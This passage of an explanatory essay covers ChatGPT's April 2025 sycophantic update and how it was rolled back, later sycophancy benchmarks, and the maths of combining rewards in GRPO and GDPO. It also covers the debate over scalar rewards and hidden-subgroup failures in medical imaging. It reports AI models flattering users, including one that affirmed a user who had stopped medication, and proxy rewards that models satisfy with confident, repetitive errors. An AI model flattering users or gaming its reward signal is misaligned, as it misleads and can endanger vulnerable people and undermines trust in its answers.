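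OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples. In one, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

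OpenAI described the older version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, it was GG, a release from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so than the withdrawn update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

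OpenAI doesn't explain why the wider public objected to a model that the test users had liked. The people who complained loudest may not have been typical, and compliments that are pleasant at first can become irritating when repeated.

An average over test users also gives very little weight to the people flattery can hurt most. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, but only about 7 people in a trial of 10,000. Some of them might even improve the trial's results, because a person whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well click thumbs-up.

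The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This reporting cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved the April version, which was in use for only a few days. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

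### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is the same idea as FrontierCode's blockers. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and focus more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had done these things, because it had published only summaries and arranged no independent check.

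OpenAI released its first figures the following month in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as another reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

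These are large improvements, and the figures from real conversations are more convincing than the offline scores. But OpenAI trained the model to lower a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score. If the two scores define sycophancy similarly, we would expect a large drop, as with the retrained hospital score. Tests that OpenAI did not design provide more useful evidence.

Those tests are less favourable. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that gives models open-ended requests for personal advice. It measures whether a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance, accepts the user's framing of a conflict or endorses doubtful conduct. GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on this benchmark. Google's Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests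 whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A model can evidently become less sycophantic in one way and remain sycophantic in another.

Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 research papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual errors. Only one covered quieter forms of deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for feedback. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy. A reward based on any single definition could therefore leave other forms in place.

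The problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder reports on a 2026 study in Science by Cheng and colleagues, who compared how often eleven models and human respondents approved of what a user had done. People approved in 39% of cases, and every model's approval rate was at least 38 percentage points higher.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update in October, made with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve answers to users in distress. It reports that 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of the company's standards after the update. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

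By August 2026, the published evidence had become harder to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, but it reports results on emotional reliance from simulated conversations designed to be difficult. The larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept to the rules in 96.1% of its messages, and its predecessor did so in 98.9%. OpenAI regards the two as comparable on this measure. It found a significant decline on self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but did not see this decline in its trials with real users.

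The crude flattery of April 2025 has probably become much rarer, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much subtler flattery has declined. The commercial pressure behind flattery also remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

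### How adding rewards together loses information

OpenAI has not explained how it combines its reward signals. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that GRPO can discard information when there are several rewards, even if every reward measures its goal perfectly and the weights are right.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. A program adds up the rewards of each answer and then compares the totals within the group:

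advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how much training raises the probability of an answer, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the totals, puts easy and hard questions on the same scale.

Two answers can each earn two yes-or-no rewards, one for being correct and one for being short, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7071. (For a group of two, the usual formula divides the sum of squares by 2 − 1 = 1.) The advantages are −0.5/0.7071 = −0.7071 and 0.5/0.7071 = 0.7071.

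If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.4142. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation that divides them have both doubled, so the advantages are again −0.7071 and 0.7071. An answer that meets both goals is therefore reinforced no more than an answer that meets one.

Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which calculates the advantage for each reward separately and then adds the results. When the totals are 0 and 2, the second answer scores higher on both correctness and length. On each reward, its advantage is 0.7071 and the first answer's is −0.7071, so the second answer's combined advantage is 1.4142. When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, so the second answer's combined advantage is 0.7071.

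| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO therefore distinguishes three situations where GRPO distinguishes two, and the difference grows with more answers or more rewards. GDPO finally rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they do not grow when engineers add a reward. Without this step, training sometimes failed.

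GDPO does not preserve every difference that GRPO loses. Suppose three answers each earn a total reward of 1, the first two for correctness and the third for being short. Liu and colleagues use this case to show that GDPO preserves such differences. The separate advantages for correctness and brevity are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added.

With four answers, the difference can remain. Suppose one answer is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and the last is wrong and long. The first three each have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each of the short ones, because only one answer was correct and GDPO gives more weight to success at the rarer goal. If two answers had been correct but long and only one short but wrong, the short one would have received the larger advantage. GDPO thus changes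 the relative weight of the goals from question to question, which may or may not be what the developer wants.

GRPO has a further problem when rewards differ in scale. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, which uses GDPO to train a model on questions about images, explains it in terms of the shared denominator. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and covariance c (a measure of whether they rise and fall together), that standard deviation is

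√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2c)

Suppose the first reward has a standard deviation of 1, so it is divided by 1 when used alone. If engineers add an unrelated second reward with a standard deviation of 2, the divisor becomes √5, or about 2.24, and the first reward has only 45% of its former influence, even though its weight is unchanged. OpenAI's primary signal could have weakened in this way, but there is no public evidence that it did. When two rewards oppose each other, c is negative and the divisor can come close to zero, which turns tiny differences between answers into large advantages.

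A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The totals 0 and 1 then give −0.5 and 0.5, and the totals 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) learning to call outside tools, such as a search function, in a prescribed format. The model learned to choose tools about as well as with GRPO, but none of its answers had the right format. With GRPO, 76.3% of answers had the right format, and with GDPO, 80.7% did. GDPO also raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. These figures are averages over five training runs.

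### When one goal is much easier than another

Liu and colleagues found that giving correctness a higher weight than brevity, the usual way to prioritize it, can fail when brevity is much easier to achieve. They trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With equal weights, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness at first declined.

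They then trained a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, with the weight on length reduced from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of answers over the limit barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, moving by no more than 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. The model clearly started to write longer answers only at 0.25.

One possible reason lies in the GRPO formula. On a hard question, all the answers in a group may be wrong. If one of two wrong answers is short and length has a weight of w, the short answer's total is w and the other's is 0. The short answer is w/2 above the mean and the standard deviation is w/√2, so w cancels out and the short answer's advantage is 0.7071 for any positive w. In GDPO the weight does not cancel within the group, but correctness still contributes nothing when every answer is wrong, so the only pressure is towards shorter wrong answers.

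A conditional reward avoids this by giving credit for the easy goal only once the model has met the hard one. Here, an answer earns the length reward only if it is correct.

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With separate rewards for correctness and length, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. The conditional reward gives the model nothing for shortening a wrong answer, which comes close to giving correctness strict priority over length. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME show the size of the effect.

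| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both methods made the model much more concise but less accurate than before. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved both conciseness and accuracy over the original model. However, about one in eight of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with one in 500 under GDPO with separate rewards. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect when the reward was conditional.

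The accuracy gains are modest outside AIME, and AIME is a small test. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so the gap of 2.9 points between GRPO and GDPO with separate rewards is less than one problem, although the model attempted each problem 16 times. On two of the other four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate for this model. GDPO kept more answers within the length limit on all five. When the researchers trained a model to write code, with a third reward for programs that ran without errors, the pass rates were close, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its answers were less often too long.

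A chatbot developer could apply the same idea by counting a thumbs-up only if the answer also passes a check for accuracy and candour. To do this, OpenAI would have needed a test for sycophancy, which it lacked in April 2025. The method also works poorly if the model almost never meets the hard goal, because meeting only the easy goal earns no reward and the model learns neither.

### Later tests and criticisms

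Other researchers have confirmed the basic problem. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish answers with the same total reward, even when their individual rewards differ greatly. *LightningRL* (2026) trained a model for both accuracy and speed, and found that normalising each reward separately produced far fewer pairs of answers with nearly identical advantages.

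Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Two is better than one*, because they trained models without correct answers to compare against. One reward measured how many of the model's answers to a question agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in its wording. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence as agreement, and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately corrected the imbalance, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 training steps. It remained stable to the end, at step 340, only when they also penalised large changes to the small share of words that were making its output less varied. Both rewards were proxies that a model could satisfy with confident, repetitive mistakes, however they were normalised.

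Correlated rewards are another difficulty. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GDPO treats each reward as if it were independent of the others. Suppose a chatbot developer uses both thumbs ratings and return visits as rewards, and flattery raises both. GDPO would give each a full share of the total, so flattery would in effect count twice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary weighted total but changes the divisor to account for correlations between rewards, while preventing the reward with the largest scale from dominating. In tests on code, tool use and the security of AI agents, this method produced better compromises between competing goals.

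Fixed weights may also be wrong for part of the training. *SAW* (2026) used the tool-calling task with GRPO and observed that the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward was still changing, so it proposes weights that change during training. Most of these papers promote their own method, which creates some incentive to stress GDPO's faults. The models were also small (8 billion parameters at most in *CorrGRPO*), and a program could calculate most of the rewards. None of this work tests what happens when one of the rewards is the approval of hundreds of millions of users.

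Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, observes that a single reward tends to favour whichever goals are easiest to optimise, but that training on several separate goals is slower and less stable.

GDPO still ends with one number for each answer. *GD²PO* (2026) points out that this makes it vulnerable when the separate advantages point in opposite directions, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes it as an implicit way of weighting rewards. In the café example, with two answers and equal weights, GDPO gives the candid answer an advantage of 0.7071 on the primary signal and −0.7071 on user ratings, and the flattering answer the reverse. Each answer's advantages add up to zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison, but if the weight on ratings is slightly higher, it learns to flatter.

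## The dispute over whether one reward number is enough

Researchers disagree about whether developers should reduce several goals to one number. Some think a single well-chosen reward can represent any mix of goals, while others think some goals lose something essential when they are converted, however they are weighted.

### The case for one reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that pursuing a single reward can account for intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. To avoid hunger, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because avoiding hunger requires all three. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings,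 attack, defence and how to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had given such skills separate objectives and then struggled to combine them.

"Reward is enough" also suggests that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence. For example, a system rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and start a company to collect them. Course slides from McGill University call this a thought experiment, which seems fair, since the paper argues from examples and reports no new tests.

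The paper discusses multiple goals only briefly. Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and they regard learning with multiple objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover. They distinguish their proposal from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a co-author, which holds that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one reward. Sutton's hypothesis matters more to an organisation with several goals, because a system could become very capable while maximising the wrong reward.

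The best argument for the reward hypothesis comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent any preferences that meet four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build on this theorem. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical. The conditions apply to a person who compares possible trips, including gambles between trips:

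- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences form a consistent ranking, with no circles.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, replacing B with A as one prize in a gamble always improves the gamble.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If the preferences meet all four, every outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. These numbers can be worked out from the person's preferences between gambles. For example, suppose a safe, punctual trip has a utility of 1 and a fatal crash has a utility of 0. If a passenger is indifferent between arriving ten minutes late for certain and a punctual trip with a one-in-a-million risk of the crash, the late trip has a utility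 of 0.999999.

Under the theorem, utility can combine safety, punctuality and energy in any way that fits the person's choices. It does not have to be a sum of separate scores, which matters for much of the dispute.

### The reply

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that AI systems should receive a list of rewards, one for each goal, an approach called multi-objective reinforcement learning. They say that learning from a single reward is a special case of this approach, not the reverse, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

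Critics of a single reward number object on mathematical grounds that weighted sums cannot reach some good compromises and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also have practical reasons for keeping the goals separate. A system that has learned about each goal separately can adapt quickly when people change their minds about the weights, while a system that has seen only the total has to learn again. Separate scores also make it easier to find out which goal the system sacrificed when something goes wrong.

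Another argument against a single reward number is that animals have several drives. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours, and it values water more relative to food as it gets thirstier. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a single reward number can also depend on how thirsty the animal is.

Vamplew and colleagues are most concerned about safety. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses all available resources to make paperclips. They think separate rewards for safety and ethics would make such an outcome less likely. But a list of rewards helps only with the goals it includes. Separate scores for solved problems and short calls, for example, would not have helped deaf callers on the support line.

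### Three policies and a coin toss

An invented example illustrates the mathematical objection. A taxi company can choose among three policies (complete rules for how the car behaves) and scores each for speed and safety. A weighted sum gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
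| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three are on the Pareto front, because none is better than another on one goal and no worse on the other. But Balanced never has the highest weighted sum. The sums for Fast and Careful add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, which beats Balanced. The winner switches directly from Careful at w = 0.49 to Fast at w = 0.51. Maximising the lower of the two scores selects Balanced.

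On a graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other, Balanced lies below the straight line from Fast to Careful. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the options, so it cannot select a point in a dent, as Balanced is. If Balanced scored 6 on both goals, it would lie beyond the line and be selected for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A good counter-argument is that the company could toss a coin before each trip and use Fast for heads and Careful for tails. The average scores would then be 5 for speed and 5 for safety, which beats Balanced on both goals. Once the company allows such mixtures, Balanced is no longer on the Pareto front, and someone who cares only about averages has no reason to choose it.

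This answer is enough for some pairs of goals. If the second goal were saving energy, light use on one trip could make up for heavy use on another. But a passenger on a dangerous trip gains nothing from the safety of the next one. The objection to weighted sums therefore holds in this example only if the goals have to be balanced on each trip.

Even then, one number is enough. The company can give each trip the lower of its two scores and average the results, which gives 0 for the coin toss and 4 for Balanced. This average is an ordinary expected utility and meets all four conditions. The example therefore counts against weighted sums but not against the utility theorem.

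The result changes if the company averages first and then takes the lower of the two averages. The coin toss now scores 5 and beats Balanced. An equally weighted sum also gives the coin toss 5, but it gives Fast and Careful 5 each as well, so it provides no reason to mix them evenly.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that someone whose preferences meet the four conditions must be using a weighted sum if they are always indifferent between gambles with the same averages on every goal. Suppose one gamble gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chances, and another gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal chances. Both average 5 on each goal, so a weighted sum scores them equally. A passenger who prefers the second gamble, because a fast trip is worthless unless it is also safe, needs a different formula.

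### Strict priorities and constraints

Under a strict priority, the taxi always chooses the safer option, and punctuality only breaks exact ties. Whether a weight on safety can achieve this depends on how the two goals are scored. If punctuality runs from 0 to 10 and safety scores always differ by at least 0.1, any safety weight above 100 is enough. If safety scores can differ by any amount, however small, no finite weight works.

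Strict priorities violate the continuity condition. A taxi that puts safety strictly ahead of punctuality would not accept any added risk of a crash, however small, to arrive on time. Every trip carries some risk, so the taxi would stay parked, which few people would want. Strict priority makes more sense for requirements that an answer either meets or fails, such as FrontierCode's blockers.

A single reward meant to put some goals ahead of others can also fail to do so. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses five primary and four secondary yes-or-no criteria. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets and nothing for the secondary ones. Any other idea earns one point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. This is meant to put the primary criteria first, but the formula as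 printed gives 7 points to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria, and only 5 to one that meets all five primary criteria. This may be a misprint, but training on the formula as printed would favour the first idea over the second.

A valuable enough task can also outweigh a large but finite weight. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a system that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, the chance that the system breaks the rule approaches certainty as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it. In a simple version of the paper's formula with a rule worth 5, the system breaks the rule about 5% of the time for a task worth 2, half the time for a task worth 5, and more than 99% of the time for a task worth 10.

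Brennan and colleagues compare this with a system that learns from experience which action people reward in each situation, and with a hard prohibition. Later training cannot undo the prohibition, even if it was a mistake. They recommend weighing the harm a single violation would do against how confidently someone can write the rule in advance. Their results come from a mathematical model and small neural networks, so they do not establish that large language models learn this way.

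A constraint is less extreme than a strict priority. It sets a minimum for one goal and maximises another. Suppose the taxi should be as fast as possible while its safety score averages at least 3. Engineers often enforce such a limit with a weight that changes during training, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

score = speed + λ × (safety − 3)

The program raises λ whenever safety is below 3 and lowers it whenever safety is above 3.

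| λ | Fast | Careful | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

When λ is below 1, Fast scores higher and safety is 3 points below the minimum, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, Careful scores higher and safety is 7 points above the minimum, so λ falls. If the program changes λ in proportion to these gaps, it ends up using Fast about 70% of the time and Careful about 30%. Speed then averages 7 and safety averages 3, which meets the minimum. No fixed weight gives this result, because even at λ = 1 Fast and Careful only tie, which doesn't determine how often to use each.

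But the limit holds only on average, and seven trips in ten have a safety score of 0. A company that wants every trip to score at least 3 has to rule out Fast completely, which leaves Balanced as the fastest policy.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate the independence condition, and the three taxi policies illustrate how. Under the limit, the company prefers Balanced to Fast, because Fast is not safe enough. Now suppose the company will use Careful on half of all trips, whichever policy it uses for the rest. Combined with Careful, Balanced averages 2 for speed and 7 for safety, and Fast averages 5 for both. Both combinations meet the limit, so the company now prefers Fast.

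This reversal is reasonable for a monthly energy budget, since energy saved on one trip can be used on another. It is much harder to defend for safety, because it would allow the company to make dangerous trips if it had made enough careful ones.

### Tasks that a step-by-step reward cannot express

The utility theorem assigns a number to a whole history of events. Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward at each step, and the standard kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the situation is just the current square, because whether going north is right depends on the previous move.

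Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, and the proof takes only a few lines. A robot alternates between two rooms and should vacuum one and mop the other, but it doesn't matter which. The rewards for vacuuming and mopping are v₁ and m₁ in the first room, and v₂ and m₂ in the second.

- The two acceptable plans earn v₁ + m₂ and m₁ + v₂.
- The two unacceptable plans earn v₁ + v₂ and m₁ + m₂.

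The rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to v₁ + m₁ + v₂ + m₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable plans. If both acceptable plans earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the larger total, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived examples. The share of such tasks rose as the acceptable behaviours became more varied.

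Bowling and colleagues answer that a step-by-step reward needs a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same first step to two possible futures must not change which of them is better, or make the difference between them larger. The cleaning task breaks this condition, since mopping the second room is better after vacuuming the first but worse after mopping it. The robot can avoid the problem by remembering what it did in the first room and treating that as part of its situation. In general, preferences that meet the original four conditions always have a reward that depends on the entire history:

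reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history before it

The difficulty is that calculating it may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They show that for any policy that involves no chance or memory, some step-by-step reward makes that policy the best one. That would often be enough if training always found the best policy, but training usually ends with an imperfect one. Under the stricter test, a step-by-step reward can combine several goals only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. This rules out strict priorities, constraints on averages and maximising the lowest average score, except in trivial cases.

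Many people are risk-averse and would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate also prove that, with the usual ways of discounting later rewards, no step-by-step reward can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across all possible histories, whereas Silver and colleagues list risk aversion among the things a reward can represent. Skalse and Abate add that specialised algorithms can handle many of the goals that ordinary rewards cannot express.

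These limits matter less for a chatbot than for a robot. Developers can score a chatbot's complete answer, so the reward can use any formula, including the lower of two scores, a condition that blocks the reward, or a length bonus that depends on correctness. A score for single answers still cannot express goals that compare averages over many answers, such as worst-group performance, which needs its own training methods.

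### How well weighted sums work in practice

Training a model on the sum of its task losses has clear theoretical limits but can still be hard to beat. Several research groups have designed alternative optimisers for models that learn many tasks at once. These optimisers work out separately how each task would change the model, then try to reconcile the changes. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each change that works against another task. Such methods usually need more memory and computing time as the number of tasks grows.

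Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared such methods with a plain sum of the losses. Their tests covered image recognition, including a dataset with 40 tasks, and reinforcement learning. No special method was consistently better than the plain sum once the sum was used with ordinary safeguards against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). The researchers suspect that the special methods had appeared to work because those methods also reduce overfitting. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also found in large experiments on language and vision that special methods did no better than traditional approaches such as a weighted average.

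This is good evidence that a developer should try a weighted sum first. But the experiments measured performance on tasks that a model can often learn together. They did not test whether a weighted sum can enforce a strict priority or protect a goal that conflicts sharply with the others.

More recent evidence from language models is mixed. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that its method beat two weighted-sum baselines when training a model on five potentially conflicting criteria. The model had only a billion parameters, and the researchers had adapted the baselines themselves. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) recommends collecting a separate set of human preferences for each goal, because a single set does not show which goal decided each comparison.

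Most developers still combine their rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model whose training added a weighted reward for length to rewards from automatic checks and reward models. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also finds that most studies reduce several rewards to one, though not always with fixed weights. One alternative, Tchebycheff scalarisation, minimises the largest shortfall from an ideal score. If the ideal for the taxi is 10 on both goals, the largest shortfall is 10 for Fast, 10 for Careful and 6 for Balanced. This method therefore selects Balanced, but it still uses only one number.

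### Writing the number down

Sometimes no suitable number exists because the preferences themselves are inconsistent. Three managers might rank the taxi policies as follows:

- Fast, Balanced, Careful
- Balanced, Careful, Fast
- Careful, Fast, Balanced

Two of the three managers prefer Fast to Balanced, two prefer Balanced to Careful, and two prefer Careful to Fast. No single score can reproduce these majority votes, because Fast would have to score higher than Balanced, Balanced higher than Careful, and Careful higher than Fast. Separate scores for speed and safety would not solve this problem either. *LEMUR* (2026) therefore treats circular preferences as a different problem from having several goals.

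More often a number exists in principle, but nobody knows what it is. The utility theorem derives the number from a person's choices, so the person has to make those choices first. Suppose the company grades each trip from 1 to 10 on safety, punctuality and energy use, which gives 1,000 possible outcomes. After setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, someone would have to answer 998 questions about gambles to find the utility of the rest. A weighted sum needs only two exchange rates between the goals, which probably explains much of its popularity, but it assumes that an extra point of safety is always worth the same amount of punctuality.

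Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if the squirrel's behaviour maximises a single reward called survival, knowing this does not help anyone build that reward. The argument does not depend on any theorem about weighted sums, and Silver and colleagues do little to answer it. They suggest people could supply the reward through ratings or surveys, but the withdrawn ChatGPT update shows that this approach can fail badly.

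*LEMUR* proposes learning several rewards from human comparisons, because developers can never observe people's true objectives directly. Standard training fits one reward to all the comparisons, so it combines preferences based on accuracy and preferences based on politeness into the same number.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that when scores are combined into one total, a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation. They call for separate scores, with strict priorities where a limit must hold. They gave four models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups of people or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly. This suggests that current models handle such cases poorly. However, the test did not compare models trained on one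 reward with models trained on several, so it cannot show that separate rewards would help.

People must still choose between goals when the rewards are separate, since the taxi can follow only one policy on any trip. But separate rewards can let them choose later, when they know more. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system learn a set of policies for different trade-offs. A person then selects one, reviews the results and switches if necessary. If the system meets a conflict it has never seen, such as a parrot loose in an automated factory, it could stop and ask. Learning so many policies takes more computing power. The person who selects Balanced over Fast still gives up 6 points of speed for 4 of safety, but can see both figures before deciding.

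## Medical image classifiers that fail on rare subgroups

Averaging over cases can hide a serious failure even when a model is trained for a single goal, such as detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The label in this example is much closer to what doctors want to know than cost was in the hospital score. But cases with the same label may differ a great deal, and the model may do badly on the ones that matter most.

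*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for subgroups that are not labelled in the data. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look quite different. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a subgroup that the model classifies poorly may well contain the dangerous cases.

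### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The collapse can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had a drain, and 80% did.

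The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested models for hip fractures and for abnormal bones and joints.

| Task | Measure | All cases | Subgroup | Subgroup score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | Chest drain | 0.94 |
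| | | | No chest drain | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture | Share found | 98.1% | Subtle fractures | 90.0% |
| | | | Fractures of the cervical type | 91.1% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware | 0.98 |
| | | | Degenerative joint disease | 0.76 |

The first model did best on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the collapse. A hospital that relied on the overall figure of 0.87 would overestimate how well the model works on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

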